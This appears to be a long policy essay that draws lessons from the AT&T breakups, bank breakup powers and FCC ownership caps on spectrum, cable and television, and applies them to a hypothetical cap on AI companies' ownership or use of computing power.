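In January 1949 the Department of Justice sued under the Sherman Act to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competitors. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, supported AT&T. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in 1954, and the government largely accepted it.

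The resulting consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, left AT&T intact. It confined the company to telecommunications, mainly its regulated telephone business. It also required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents to almost anyone without charge, and its later patents at reasonable rates. A congressional committee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" as an antitrust measure, because Western Electric kept its hold on the equipment market.

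The decree did increase innovation, but in other industries. Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, as a sign that they were building on Bell's inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents issued before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other firms, matched by year of issue, technology class and number of early citations. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17 percent more than the matched ones. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, established firms.

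None of this increase occurred in telephone equipment. A manufacturer could now use Bell's inventions for free but still had almost nobody to sell telephones to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. In fields such as electronics, licensees could sell to anyone. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. The ban on Bell entering other industries may have helped there too, since licensees did not have to worry about competition from Bell, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of the free patents.

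### The breakup of 1984

The Department of Justice sued AT&T again in November 1974. By then the company employed about a million people and supplied more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service. The government accused it of refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other firms' equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric.

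The trial began in 1981 under a new head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, William Baxter, who believed that regulation itself encouraged this behaviour. If regulators limit what a company can earn from local calls, it can still profit by using its local monopoly to help its less regulated businesses. Baxter therefore wanted to separate the local networks from everything that depended on them.

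AT&T agreed to the breakup on January 8, 1982. Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement that August after requiring changes, and the separation took effect on January 1, 1984. The local telephone companies became seven regional ones, often called the Baby Bells. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The settlement also lifted the 1956 restrictions on its business, so it could now sell computers.

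Like Standard Oil, AT&T gave its existing shareholders shares in the new companies. Common ownership mattered much less for AT&T because it had millions of shareholders and none as dominant as Rockefeller. The regional companies also operated at a different stage of the business from AT&T and had good reason to buy from whoever offered the best deal. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, the Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986.

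The regional companies still had local monopolies, so the decree restricted how they could use them. They had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their networks, so that customers could eventually choose any carrier without dialling extra digits. The decree divided their territory into about 160 areas and barred them from carrying calls between areas. They could not manufacture equipment or, at first, provide information services such as electronic news.

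A regional company could ask Greene for a waiver if it could show that there was no substantial possibility it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. Greene, a trial judge, thus became a second national telephone regulator alongside the FCC. Crandall reports that the companies filed 35 to 40 requests a year in the first eight years, and that by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. New technology kept raising questions the decree's drafters had not anticipated, such as whether a regional company's internet service could send data across an area boundary. Greene lifted the ban on information services in 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider it.

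Congress ended the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let a regional company offer long-distance service to its local customers in a state once the FCC found, using a 14-point checklist, that the company had opened its local network to competitors. The FCC gave its first approval, for New York, in December 1999, and the regional companies had approval throughout their territories by the end of 2003.

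The seven regional companies created by AT&T's breakup began merging in the 1990s. SBC, originally the regional company for Texas and neighbouring states, bought two of the others that decade. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name, and in 2006 it bought a third regional company, BellSouth. Bell Atlantic bought its neighbour NYNEX, became Verizon and acquired MCI, AT&T's main long-distance competitor. Within 23 years of the breakup, the seven regional companies had become three, two of which owned the largest long-distance businesses. Competition from mobile and cable networks kept them from rebuilding the old monopoly, but local and long-distance service were no longer separate.

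### What happened to prices, costs and innovation

Long-distance calls became much cheaper after 1984, and AT&T's share of the business fell to a little over half by the mid-1990s. But much of the price cut came from lower access charges, the fees that long-distance companies had to pay local companies to start and finish each call. These fees had long subsidised local service. The FCC cut them from about 17 cents a minute in 1984 to about 7 cents in the early 1990s, and recovered some of the money through a new monthly charge on every telephone line.

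Suppose a long-distance call cost 40 cents a minute in 1984 and 25 cents a few years later. If lower access charges accounted for 10 cents of that 15-cent drop, the long-distance company's own part of the price fell by only 5 cents, from 23 to 18. In 1993 the economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor made this kind of adjustment with real prices and concluded that lower access charges more than accounted for the fall in prices since the breakup. On their figures, competition had not made prices fall any faster than before. Households that made few long-distance calls could end up paying more.

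Economists also disagreed about whether the Bell System was a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the industry's whole output at lower cost than two firms could, however they divided it. David Evans and James Heckman tested this with annual Bell data from 1947 to 1977 and rejected it, which suggested that a breakup need not raise costs. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Toshiyuki Sueyoshi reanalysed the same data with a different statistical method and reached the opposite conclusion. Both studies relied on about thirty observations of one integrated company, which are weak evidence about the costs of the separate companies a breakup would create.

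The evidence on innovation is stronger. Watzinger and Schnitzer identified 232 technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with 6,144 related technologies in which it had received fewer. Patenting followed the same path in both groups until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison would predict, an increase of 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 31.1 percent). Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from firms that already held patents, many of them in closely related technologies.

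Many people had feared that breaking up AT&T would harm Bell Laboratories. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose past patenting had matched Bell's. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, but about 16 more that were highly cited. IBM made up almost half of the mix, and the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that encouraged IBM to invent more, the estimated drop is too large.

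Patents can also increase because companies become more willing to file them. But research spending by other telecommunications companies rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales in 1983, which suggests a real change. Some of the gain went abroad. As foreign manufacturers began selling to the regional companies, the United States went from a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988.

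### Would a rule have done as well?

Crandall accepts that competition increased after 1984 but calls the breakup "a case of overkill". By 1984, microwave radio and then optical fibre had made it practical to build a competing long-distance network, and the FCC had begun letting competitors in as early as 1969. They still needed equal access to local customers. Crandall argues that the FCC could have ordered AT&T to provide it without splitting up the company or leaving a judge to settle disputes for twelve years. The 1984 decree imposed equal access and the breakup together, so studies of what happened afterwards cannot easily separate their effects.

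This argument is strong on prices, because access charges and equal access explain most of what happened to them. It is weaker on what the FCC would have done. Crandall himself says the FCC had lost control of the process by the mid-1970s, tried to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service and then failed to regulate the connections between carriers. His alternative would have required the same agency to enforce a demanding conduct rule against a company that would gain from every delay. He could reply that equal access is easier to check than the connection terms the FCC had struggled with, since the test is whether a customer can reach MCI by dialling normally.

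The 1956 decree is the best evidence against him. It gave competitors Bell's technology but left Bell in control of the customers, and innovation in telephone equipment did not rise. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the breakup achieved more than decades of regulation had. They found that patenting in Bell's technologies rose by 16.1 percent even when they left out software and data patents, which changes in patent law and FCC policy would have affected most. The breakup probably increased innovation, but how much it contributed depends on how well an equal-access rule would have worked by itself.

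Crandall's wider survey is more discouraging for anyone who would break up AI companies. *The AT&T Divestiture* (Crandall 2007) reported no evidence of higher output or lower prices after 18 of the 19 antitrust decrees studied. Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a breakup order, when he wrote the 2001 paper, and the data for many of the older cases are too poor to show a benefit even if there was one. But his count of past cases is useful. Of 63 monopolisation cases up to 1996 that ended in divestiture or dissolution, only three, including AT&T, involved a single firm that had not relied on mergers or on collusion with others.

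A company that grew organically may lack the separate parts that a company built from mergers can usually sell. In 1953 a judge refused to split United Shoe Machinery, which supplied most American shoemaking machines, because it made all of them in one factory. He relied instead on conduct rules, such as shorter leases and an obligation to sell machines as well as rent them out. The company's share of the market fell from about 85 to 62 percent in ten years, and in 1969 it had to sell about a third of its remaining shoe-machinery business. An AI company could sell a data centre fairly easily, but splitting the team that trains its models would be harder, as dividing United Shoe's factory would have been.

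### Breakup powers over banks

American bank regulators can order some breakups without suing. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, the Federal Reserve can make a company sell a subsidiary that seriously endangers its bank. It can also make a financial group give up its non-bank businesses if the group is no longer well capitalised and well managed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added two more powers, both aimed at the largest firms.

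Section 121 covers bank holding companies with at least $250 billion of assets. If the Federal Reserve finds that one poses "a grave threat" to the country's financial stability, and two-thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council agree, the Fed can restrict the company's mergers and products or make it end certain activities. If those steps are not enough, the Fed can make the company sell assets.

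Section 165(d) requires large banks to write "living wills", which are plans for winding the bank down in bankruptcy without a bailout. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly decide that a plan is not credible, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth. If the bank still hasn't fixed the problem two years later, the regulators can order it to sell parts of its business.

Omarova and Steele found in 2024 that neither power had led to a forced breakup. Regulators came closest under section 165(d). In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks, and that December they barred Wells Fargo from buying non-bank companies or setting up new international banking units because it had not corrected its plan. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after Wells Fargo submitted a better plan. Omarova and Steele attribute the Federal Reserve's long reluctance to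 break up banks partly to reasonable caution and partly to its neglect of the dangers of concentrated power.

The design of the powers also makes them hard to use. A bank would nearly always rather rewrite its plan within two years than lose a business. Regulators are most likely to see a grave threat during a crisis, when buyers are scarce and announcing the finding could start a run on the bank. The threat of regulation may still have some effect. General Electric sold most of GE Capital in 2015 and 2016, partly to escape stricter supervision under Dodd-Frank.

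Section 11 of the utility act required the SEC to bring every registered holding company within the limit, in good times and bad. Under Dodd-Frank, by contrast, a bank has to sell something only after regulators decide that it is dangerous or that its plan has failed. An AI law that allowed a regulator to order divestiture only in an emergency could easily go unused for the same reasons.

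## How did limits on spectrum, cable and television ownership fare?

The FCC has mostly used caps to keep companies from getting too big, so it has seldom had to break one up. It limited how much radio spectrum a mobile phone company could hold, what share of subscribers a cable company could serve and what share of households a television company could reach. These caps limit an input or an audience, like proposals to cap an AI company's computing power or number of users. The FCC abolished the spectrum cap in 2003, and a court threw out the cable cap in 2009. In August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the television cap too, but the repeal has not yet taken effect.

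### Spectrum for mobile phones

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that carries calls and data. The more a carrier has, the more customers it can serve from the same towers. In the early 1990s most parts of the United States had only two mobile carriers, with 25 megahertz each. The FCC was about to auction another 120 megahertz, and in 1994 it adopted a cap to stop any company from buying too much of it.

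The limit of 45 megahertz in any local area was a quarter of the roughly 180 megahertz the cap covered, which left room for at least four carriers. The limit therefore had a simple rationale, provided that four was the right number of competitors.

By 2001 Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream (later T-Mobile) had all reached the 45-megahertz limit in several markets, according to *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel 2001). Carriers complained that they were running short of capacity in the busiest cities. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth* (2001) called the cap "a drastic regulatory remedy" in search of a problem. Nancy Victory, writing for the Bush administration, called for immediate repeal, arguing that competition was already vigorous and that regulators had other ways to stop harmful mergers. But the cap may have helped create that competition,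 so vigorous competition was a weak reason to repeal it.

In November 2001 the FCC (2001) raised its spectrum cap to 55 megahertz in all areas, the limit that already applied in rural areas, and set the cap to expire on January 1, 2003. After that, it would review each deal separately.

The FCC settled on a way to review wireless mergers in 2004, when Cingular bought AT&T Wireless. It looked closely at any local market where the merged company would hold at least 70 megahertz, a little over a third of the spectrum then usable for mobile service. The FCC can still approve a deal that exceeds this threshold, called the spectrum screen, with or without requiring the company to sell licences.

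As the FCC released more spectrum, it raised the screen to keep it at about a third of the total. By the mid-2010s, a fixed cap of 45 megahertz would have been unreasonably low, limiting each carrier to about 8 percent of the nearly 600 megahertz that the FCC counted as suitable for mobile service. The FCC could have avoided this and still kept a firm limit by capping each carrier's share at 25 percent.

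When the cap expired, there were six national carriers. Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless and Sprint's merger with Nextel reduced them to four by the end of 2005. The Department of Justice sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011, and AT&T abandoned the deal. In 2020 T-Mobile bought Sprint, which left three. The FCC approved that deal even though the merged company exceeded the screen in many areas. Regulators had hoped that Dish, a satellite television company, would become the fourth carrier, but in 2025 its parent agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX.

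The end of the cap probably made the first of these mergers easier. Cingular and AT&T Wireless overlapped in many cities, and under a 45-megahertz limit they would have had to sell many more licences, which would have made the deal less attractive. The fall from six carriers to three is harder to attribute to the cap's removal. The cap was local, so two carriers with little overlap could have merged under it. Building a national network was also becoming more expensive, which favoured large companies. By 2020 so much had changed that nobody can say what the limit would have been if the FCC had kept a cap.

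Spectrum also differs from computing power because carriers can't make more of it, so whatever one carrier holds is unavailable to the others. Chipmakers can make more chips, so a large order from one AI company deprives its competitors only while chips are scarce.

### The 30 percent limit on cable companies

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve, because it worried that a few large companies could decide which channels Americans could watch. The FCC set the limit at 30 percent in 1993 but suspended it while the courts considered whether the law was constitutional. The suspension lasted until 2000, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law.

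By then the FCC had changed how it counted subscribers, and the cap was looser than it looked. The total included satellite television customers, so a cable company with no satellite business could serve 36.7 percent of cable subscribers. The FCC also left out customers a company gained by laying cable in competition with an existing operator or by serving an area under a new franchise. In practice the cap, like the one on bank deposits, mainly restricted mergers.

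The FCC based its number on what a new channel needed to survive. It estimated that a typical channel needed 15 million subscribers, or nearly 19 percent of the 80 million in the country, and rounded this up to 20 percent. But a channel reached only about half the customers of the companies that agreed to carry it, so it needed access to companies serving 40 percent of the market. The FCC called this 40 percent the "open field".

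A 60 percent cap would leave 40 percent of the market open to a channel if only the largest company refused to carry it. The FCC wanted a channel to survive refusals by the two largest companies, so it halved the cap to 30 percent.

The D.C. Circuit rejected that last step in *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). Congress had told the FCC to stop cable companies from "unfairly" blocking channels through their size or joint action. The FCC had no evidence that companies had colluded to reject a channel or were likely to, and the court did not think it was unfair for two companies to reject one independently. The evidence therefore supported a cap of 60 percent at most.

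The court demanded strong evidence because the cap restricted speech. The First Amendment protects cable companies because they choose which channels to offer, much as an editor chooses what to print, and a limit on subscribers restricts how many people they can reach. (An AI company might make a similar argument against a limit on its users.) The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must be pursuing an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than that aim requires.

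The court had upheld the 1992 law because preserving competition and giving the public a variety of sources were important enough aims. But it wrote that constitutional "authority to impose some limit is not authority to impose any limit imaginable," so the FCC still had to justify the particular number it chose.

In the same ruling, the court rejected a second limit, which barred a cable company from filling more than 40 percent of its channels with programming from companies in which it had a stake. The court said the FCC seemed "to have plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". The agency's own review had found that none of the five largest cable companies showed a pattern of favouring its own channels. The FCC had not explained why 50 percent would be too high or 30 percent too low, or why the limit should apply where a cable company faced real competition.

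The D.C. Circuit accepted that any numerical line is somewhat arbitrary and that no agency could show why 40 percent was better than 39 or 41. An agency may rely on informed predictions and act before the harm occurs, and its cap may also cover companies that do not already have market power. But the agency must have evidence that the danger is real and be able to explain how the number follows from that evidence.

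This is a demanding standard for a cap meant to prevent something that has never happened, because evidence of collusion between cable companies might appear only after they had become large enough to collude. But the FCC had offered little beyond the general point that collusion is easier among fewer firms, which is true in every industry and could justify a cap at almost any level.

### The second attempt

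The FCC tried again in 2008 and again arrived at a cap of 30 percent. This time it set out to protect a new channel from refusal by a single company, an aim that had previously implied a cap of 60 percent.

| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needed | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| Total subscribers | about 80 million | about 96 million |
| Share of a carrier's customers reached | 50% | 27.42% |
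| Open field required | 40% | 70% |
| Refusals a channel had to survive | 2 | 1 |
| Resulting cap | 30% | 30% |

Almost all of the change came from the estimate of what share of a cable company's customers would receive a channel once the company carried it. The FCC had cut this estimate nearly in half because cable companies now put many new channels in digital packages that fewer households bought. Had it kept the old figure of 50 percent, the open field needed under the new data would have been about 40 percent, which would have allowed a cap of about 60 percent.

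The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), mainly because the FCC had not properly considered competition from satellite television. The judges were also openly sceptical that such a different calculation had produced the same number, and they found it odd that channels would have more trouble reaching viewers when cable systems had far more room for them.

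Satellite companies served about a third of subscribers by then, and almost half of their customers had previously had cable. If a cable company refused to carry a popular channel, some of its customers could switch to satellite. The D.C. Circuit had told the FCC in 2001 to take account of this. The FCC replied that measuring the effect would be "quite difficult" and gave several reasons why customers might not switch, mostly without evidence. One was that viewers can't judge a programme until they have watched it. The court answered that channels can tell viewers about their programmes through advertising.

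Courts sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while an agency repairs it. This court refused because the FCC had already failed twice and the cap would continue to burden speech. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply without the cap. Comcast, the largest cable company, then had 26 percent of subscribers (ABC News, *Court rejects FCC cable ownership limit of 30% market share* (2009)), so the 30 percent cap had left it little room for a large purchase.

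The court was right that a model of whether a channel can survive should include satellite companies, which carry channels to a third of the country. The FCC might have done better to defend a higher limit. In its 2001 ruling, the court had come close to approving a 60 percent limit, and had also suggested that a company with a smaller share might be able to force channels to sell it a stake or sign exclusive contracts. Evidence of that might have supported a limit between 30 and 60 percent.

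Regulators stopped the next very large cable merger without the cap. When Comcast tried to buy Time Warner Cable in 2014, it offered to sell enough systems to stay below 30 percent of subscribers, although the limit no longer existed. It dropped the deal in 2015 because the Department of Justice and the FCC opposed it, largely over its effect on internet service, which a cap on television subscribers would not have addressed.

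### The national television cap

The television cap is the oldest of the three. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order repealing the cap, describes how the limit on one owner's stations changed.

| Year | Limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations | FCC |
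| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching 25% of households | FCC |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households (never took effect) | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |

The FCC added the audience limit in 1985 because a company with only twelve stations could reach many people by buying them in the largest cities. The limit counts every household with a television in a station's market, whether or not anyone there watches the station. Broadcasters object that this greatly exaggerates their influence, since only a small percentage of Americans are watching broadcast television at any given minute. But a station that attracts more viewers with better programmes doesn't bring its owner any closer to the limit.

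By 2003 the FCC's main reason for its cap on television ownership was to protect local stations from the national networks. A network such as CBS owns some of the stations that show its programmes, and the rest, called affiliates, have independent owners. If a network owned stations almost everywhere, its affiliates would have less power to turn down its programmes in favour of local ones. The FCC set the cap at 45 percent partly so that a network's own stations could not reach more people than its affiliates combined.

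Congress cut the limit to 39 percent the following year. The choice had less to do with local programming than with Viacom and News Corporation, the owners of CBS and Fox, which had already passed 35 percent. Each reached just under 39 percent, so the new limit let them keep all their stations. The FCC would have had a hard time defending such a compromise under the standard in the cable cases, but Congress doesn't have to explain its numbers as an agency does.

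### The discount that outlived its reason

In 1985 the FCC decided to count only half the households in a market toward a company's national reach if its station there broadcast on ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels. Analogue UHF signals didn't travel as well as those on the lower, very high frequency channels, so UHF stations reached fewer people. With this discount, a company that owned only UHF stations could cover 78 percent of the country's households and still comply with the 39 percent cap.

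The reason for the discount disappeared when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in June 2009, because UHF works at least as well as VHF for digital signals, and often better. But the FCC did not abolish the discount until August 2016, and it restored it in April 2017 after protests from companies with UHF stations.

Abolishing the discount would cut a UHF owner's limit from 78 percent to 39, so the FCC reasonably argued that it should first ask whether 39 percent was still the right number. It promised a full review of the discount and the limit. The review took nine years, during which companies could keep growing under a discount that no longer had a technical basis.

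Opponents challenged the return of the discount, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case for lack of standing, because they had not shown that the decision harmed them in a way a court could remedy. Comcast had easily met this requirement in 2009 with an executive's statement that the company would have pursued a particular deal if not for the cap. A company that wants to grow can usually point to a specific loss, whereas the harm from concentration is spread across millions of viewers. So a regulator that tightens a cap is more likely to have to defend its reasoning in court than one that loosens it.

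### Nexstar and the vote to repeal

In March 2026, FCC staff approved Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA, a $6.2 billion merger of two large owners of local stations. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the merged company would reach 54.5 percent of households even after the UHF discount. Without the discount, it would reach about 80 percent. The staff waived the 39 percent cap and, in many cities, the limits on local ownership.

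The order instead emphasised that Nexstar would own 259 of the country's 1,777 full-power stations, or less than 15 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a station in New York reaches far more people than one in Montana, so the number of stations is a poor measure of a company's audience.

The staff also used the networks' power, an old argument for the cap, to support the merger. They reasoned that the networks had become so strong that affiliates needed a large owner to bargain for them, and Nexstar mainly owns affiliates. This is a fair criticism of the cap, which treated a network and a group of affiliates alike although the FCC was mostly worried about networks. It justifies the merger less well, because Nexstar could also use its size to charge cable and satellite companies more for its stations. Nexstar promised to extend its existing rates for a time and to produce more local news.

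A court paused the Nexstar-TEGNA merger soon after the FCC approved it (Antenna, *FCC Approves Nexstar-TEGNA Merger, Court Pauses It*, 2026). In July the D.C. Circuit dismissed appeals against the approval (Jacobson, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*, 2026), but states, satellite companies and cable groups were still suing to stop the merger (Law360, *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal*).

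On August 6 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal its cap on broadcast TV ownership. The FCC (2026) said it would judge each deal by its effects on competition, local service and the variety of viewpoints. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, reported one expert's warning that this would let the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, "shake down" broadcasters. The danger exists under any chairman, because a company that needs an official's approval has a reason to please that official, and these companies produce news. A fixed cap gives officials less to bargain with, though much of that advantage disappears if they can waive the cap.

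The legal dispute is about whether the FCC may repeal a limit that Congress chose. In 2004 Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent, and the FCC argues that it can modify them again. The D.C. Circuit had supported that reading in 2002, when it considered similar wording in the 1996 law. The court called that law's 35 percent limit only a starting point, and added that Congress could have written the cap into the statute itself to stop the FCC from changing it. Congress reused the wording two years later. The FCC (2026) also noted that chairs from both parties had claimed the power to change the cap.

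*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) dissents, arguing that only Congress can change the limit. The history supports her. Congress acted to reverse the FCC's recent increase to 45 percent, removed the cap from the FCC's regular reviews of its ownership rules, and gave any company that exceeded 39 percent two years to comply. It is hard to believe that Congress rejected 45 percent but meant to let the FCC abolish the cap. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must also interpret such a law themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading.

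In late November, a coalition of unions and nonprofits asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal of the cap while it hears their challenge (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Pay-television groups filed similar challenges in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). These groups may find it easier to show standing than the opponents of the UHF discount did, because their members pay broadcasters for the right to carry stations. Unless a court steps in, the cap will end on January 11, 2027. Congress could have avoided the dispute by writing the limit into the statute as a direct prohibition, as it did for bank deposits.

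## How would a cap on computing power work?

The television cap counted every household a station could reach, whether or not anyone there watched it. A cap on computing power would raise a similar problem, because the companies that own most of the world's AI chips rent many of them to other companies.

### Who holds the chips

The best public figures on chip ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates holdings from company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres. It estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million of these, or 25 percent, and that Chinese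 companies together owned just over 5 percent.

The companies that use the most compute to develop AI often don't own it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, while owning very little. The median estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

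| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5.0% | 6.2% |
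| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The last column assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. If it takes six months, only about 12 million chips were operating, and OpenAI's share was 14.5 percent.

The total has since grown quickly. In July 2026 Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million, but the figure is rough because some of those centres were unfinished. It is consistent with growth by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Epoch's ownership shares still stop at the end of 2025 because it had not finalised its data for the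 following quarter.

The ownership figures also have gaps. Epoch AI does not count chips smuggled into China (other researchers estimate more than 100,000 in 2024), chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, unsold chips, or chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also does not record which country a chip is in. When a technology company shares ownership of a data centre with outside investors, Epoch may attribute the whole data centre to the technology company. About a quarter of the world's compute belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers and Chinese companies, and Epoch can identify only some of them.

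These gaps don't change the broad picture, but a law would need more precise figures. Epoch puts Google's own chips alone at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million difference is most of what a 10 percent cap would have let any company own.

### A 10 percent cap on ownership

Suppose a law had barred any company from owning more than 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The limit would have been 2 million H100-equivalents. Under a hard cap, Google would have had to give up 3 million of its 5 million, or 60 percent. Meta, with about 2.3 million, would have had to give up 300,000. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle held about 6.9 million between them, so at least one of them was also over the limit. Together the five would have had to give up at least 4.2 million, about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

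Google would have had trouble selling so many chips. Almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents were TPUs, which it designs for its own data centres. Even if it had sold all its other chips, it would still have had to sell about half of its TPUs.

Google would now find buyers for its chips more easily. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of compute commitments tied to them (Parekh (2026)). But a forced sale to OpenAI and Anthropic would move chips from the largest owner to two of the leading developers. That might weaken Google's position in cloud computing without making advanced AI less concentrated.

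A gentler law could let Google keep its chips but stop it from buying more until its share fell to 10 percent. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. If it tripled again, to 60 million, Google's 5 million would be about 8 percent. At that rate, Google would reach 10 percent in about ten months. Freezing a company's purchases reduces its share much faster in AI than in banking, because the total grows much faster.

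The calculation assumes other companies would buy the chips Google could not. If Google would have bought a quarter of the 40 million new H100-equivalents and nobody else bought that quarter instead, the total would reach only 50 million and Google's share would be 10 percent.

A freeze would also reduce Google's share of the capacity to run AI agents more than its share of H100-equivalents. That unit compares chips by their top speed at one kind of arithmetic, but newer chips have improved even more at running agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents with a 2.6-fold rise in computing power. If a company with 25 percent of both stopped buying chips for a year, its share of computing power would fall to 9.6 percent and its share of the capacity to run agents to 5.4 percent.

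A cap that covered only mergers would rarely apply, since these companies grow mainly by buying chips. It would not have stopped SpaceX from buying xAI, which had only about 3 percent of the world's compute.

Whatever form the cap took, its denominator would need frequent updates. An annual figure, like the one for the limit on bank liabilities, would soon be out of date. If a regulator applied a 10 percent cap to last year's 20 million H100-equivalents when the world already had 60 million, the real limit would be 3.3 percent. Updating the total every month would avoid this, but a company just below the limit could then exceed it without buying any chips if its competitors retired old ones or cancelled orders.

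### Owning, using and buying

An ownership cap would miss OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent almost all their compute. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. An ownership cap would count those chips against SpaceX, which owns xAI, even though Anthropic uses them.

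A cap on use would count the chips a company can run, whoever owns them. The law would still have to define who is using a chip. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI gets some of the revenue but does not control the chips. Epoch estimates that counting these chips might add 25 percent to OpenAI's total, which would raise its share of all chips sold from 8.7 to about 11 percent and put it over a 10 percent cap.

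The law would also have to define which of a company's computing power counts toward the cap. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest goes to Google DeepMind and to products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI (2026) therefore warns against treating all of a parent company's chips as available to its AI lab. If the law counted only DeepMind's use, Google would probably have been under a 10 percent cap at the end of 2025. Google would have been over the cap, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, if the law counted everything it ran for itself.

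A cap on use would restrict more developers over time, because the leading ones have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled, which increased its share by about a third. In one of Epoch's scenarios, two developers start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power and, at those growth rates, reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

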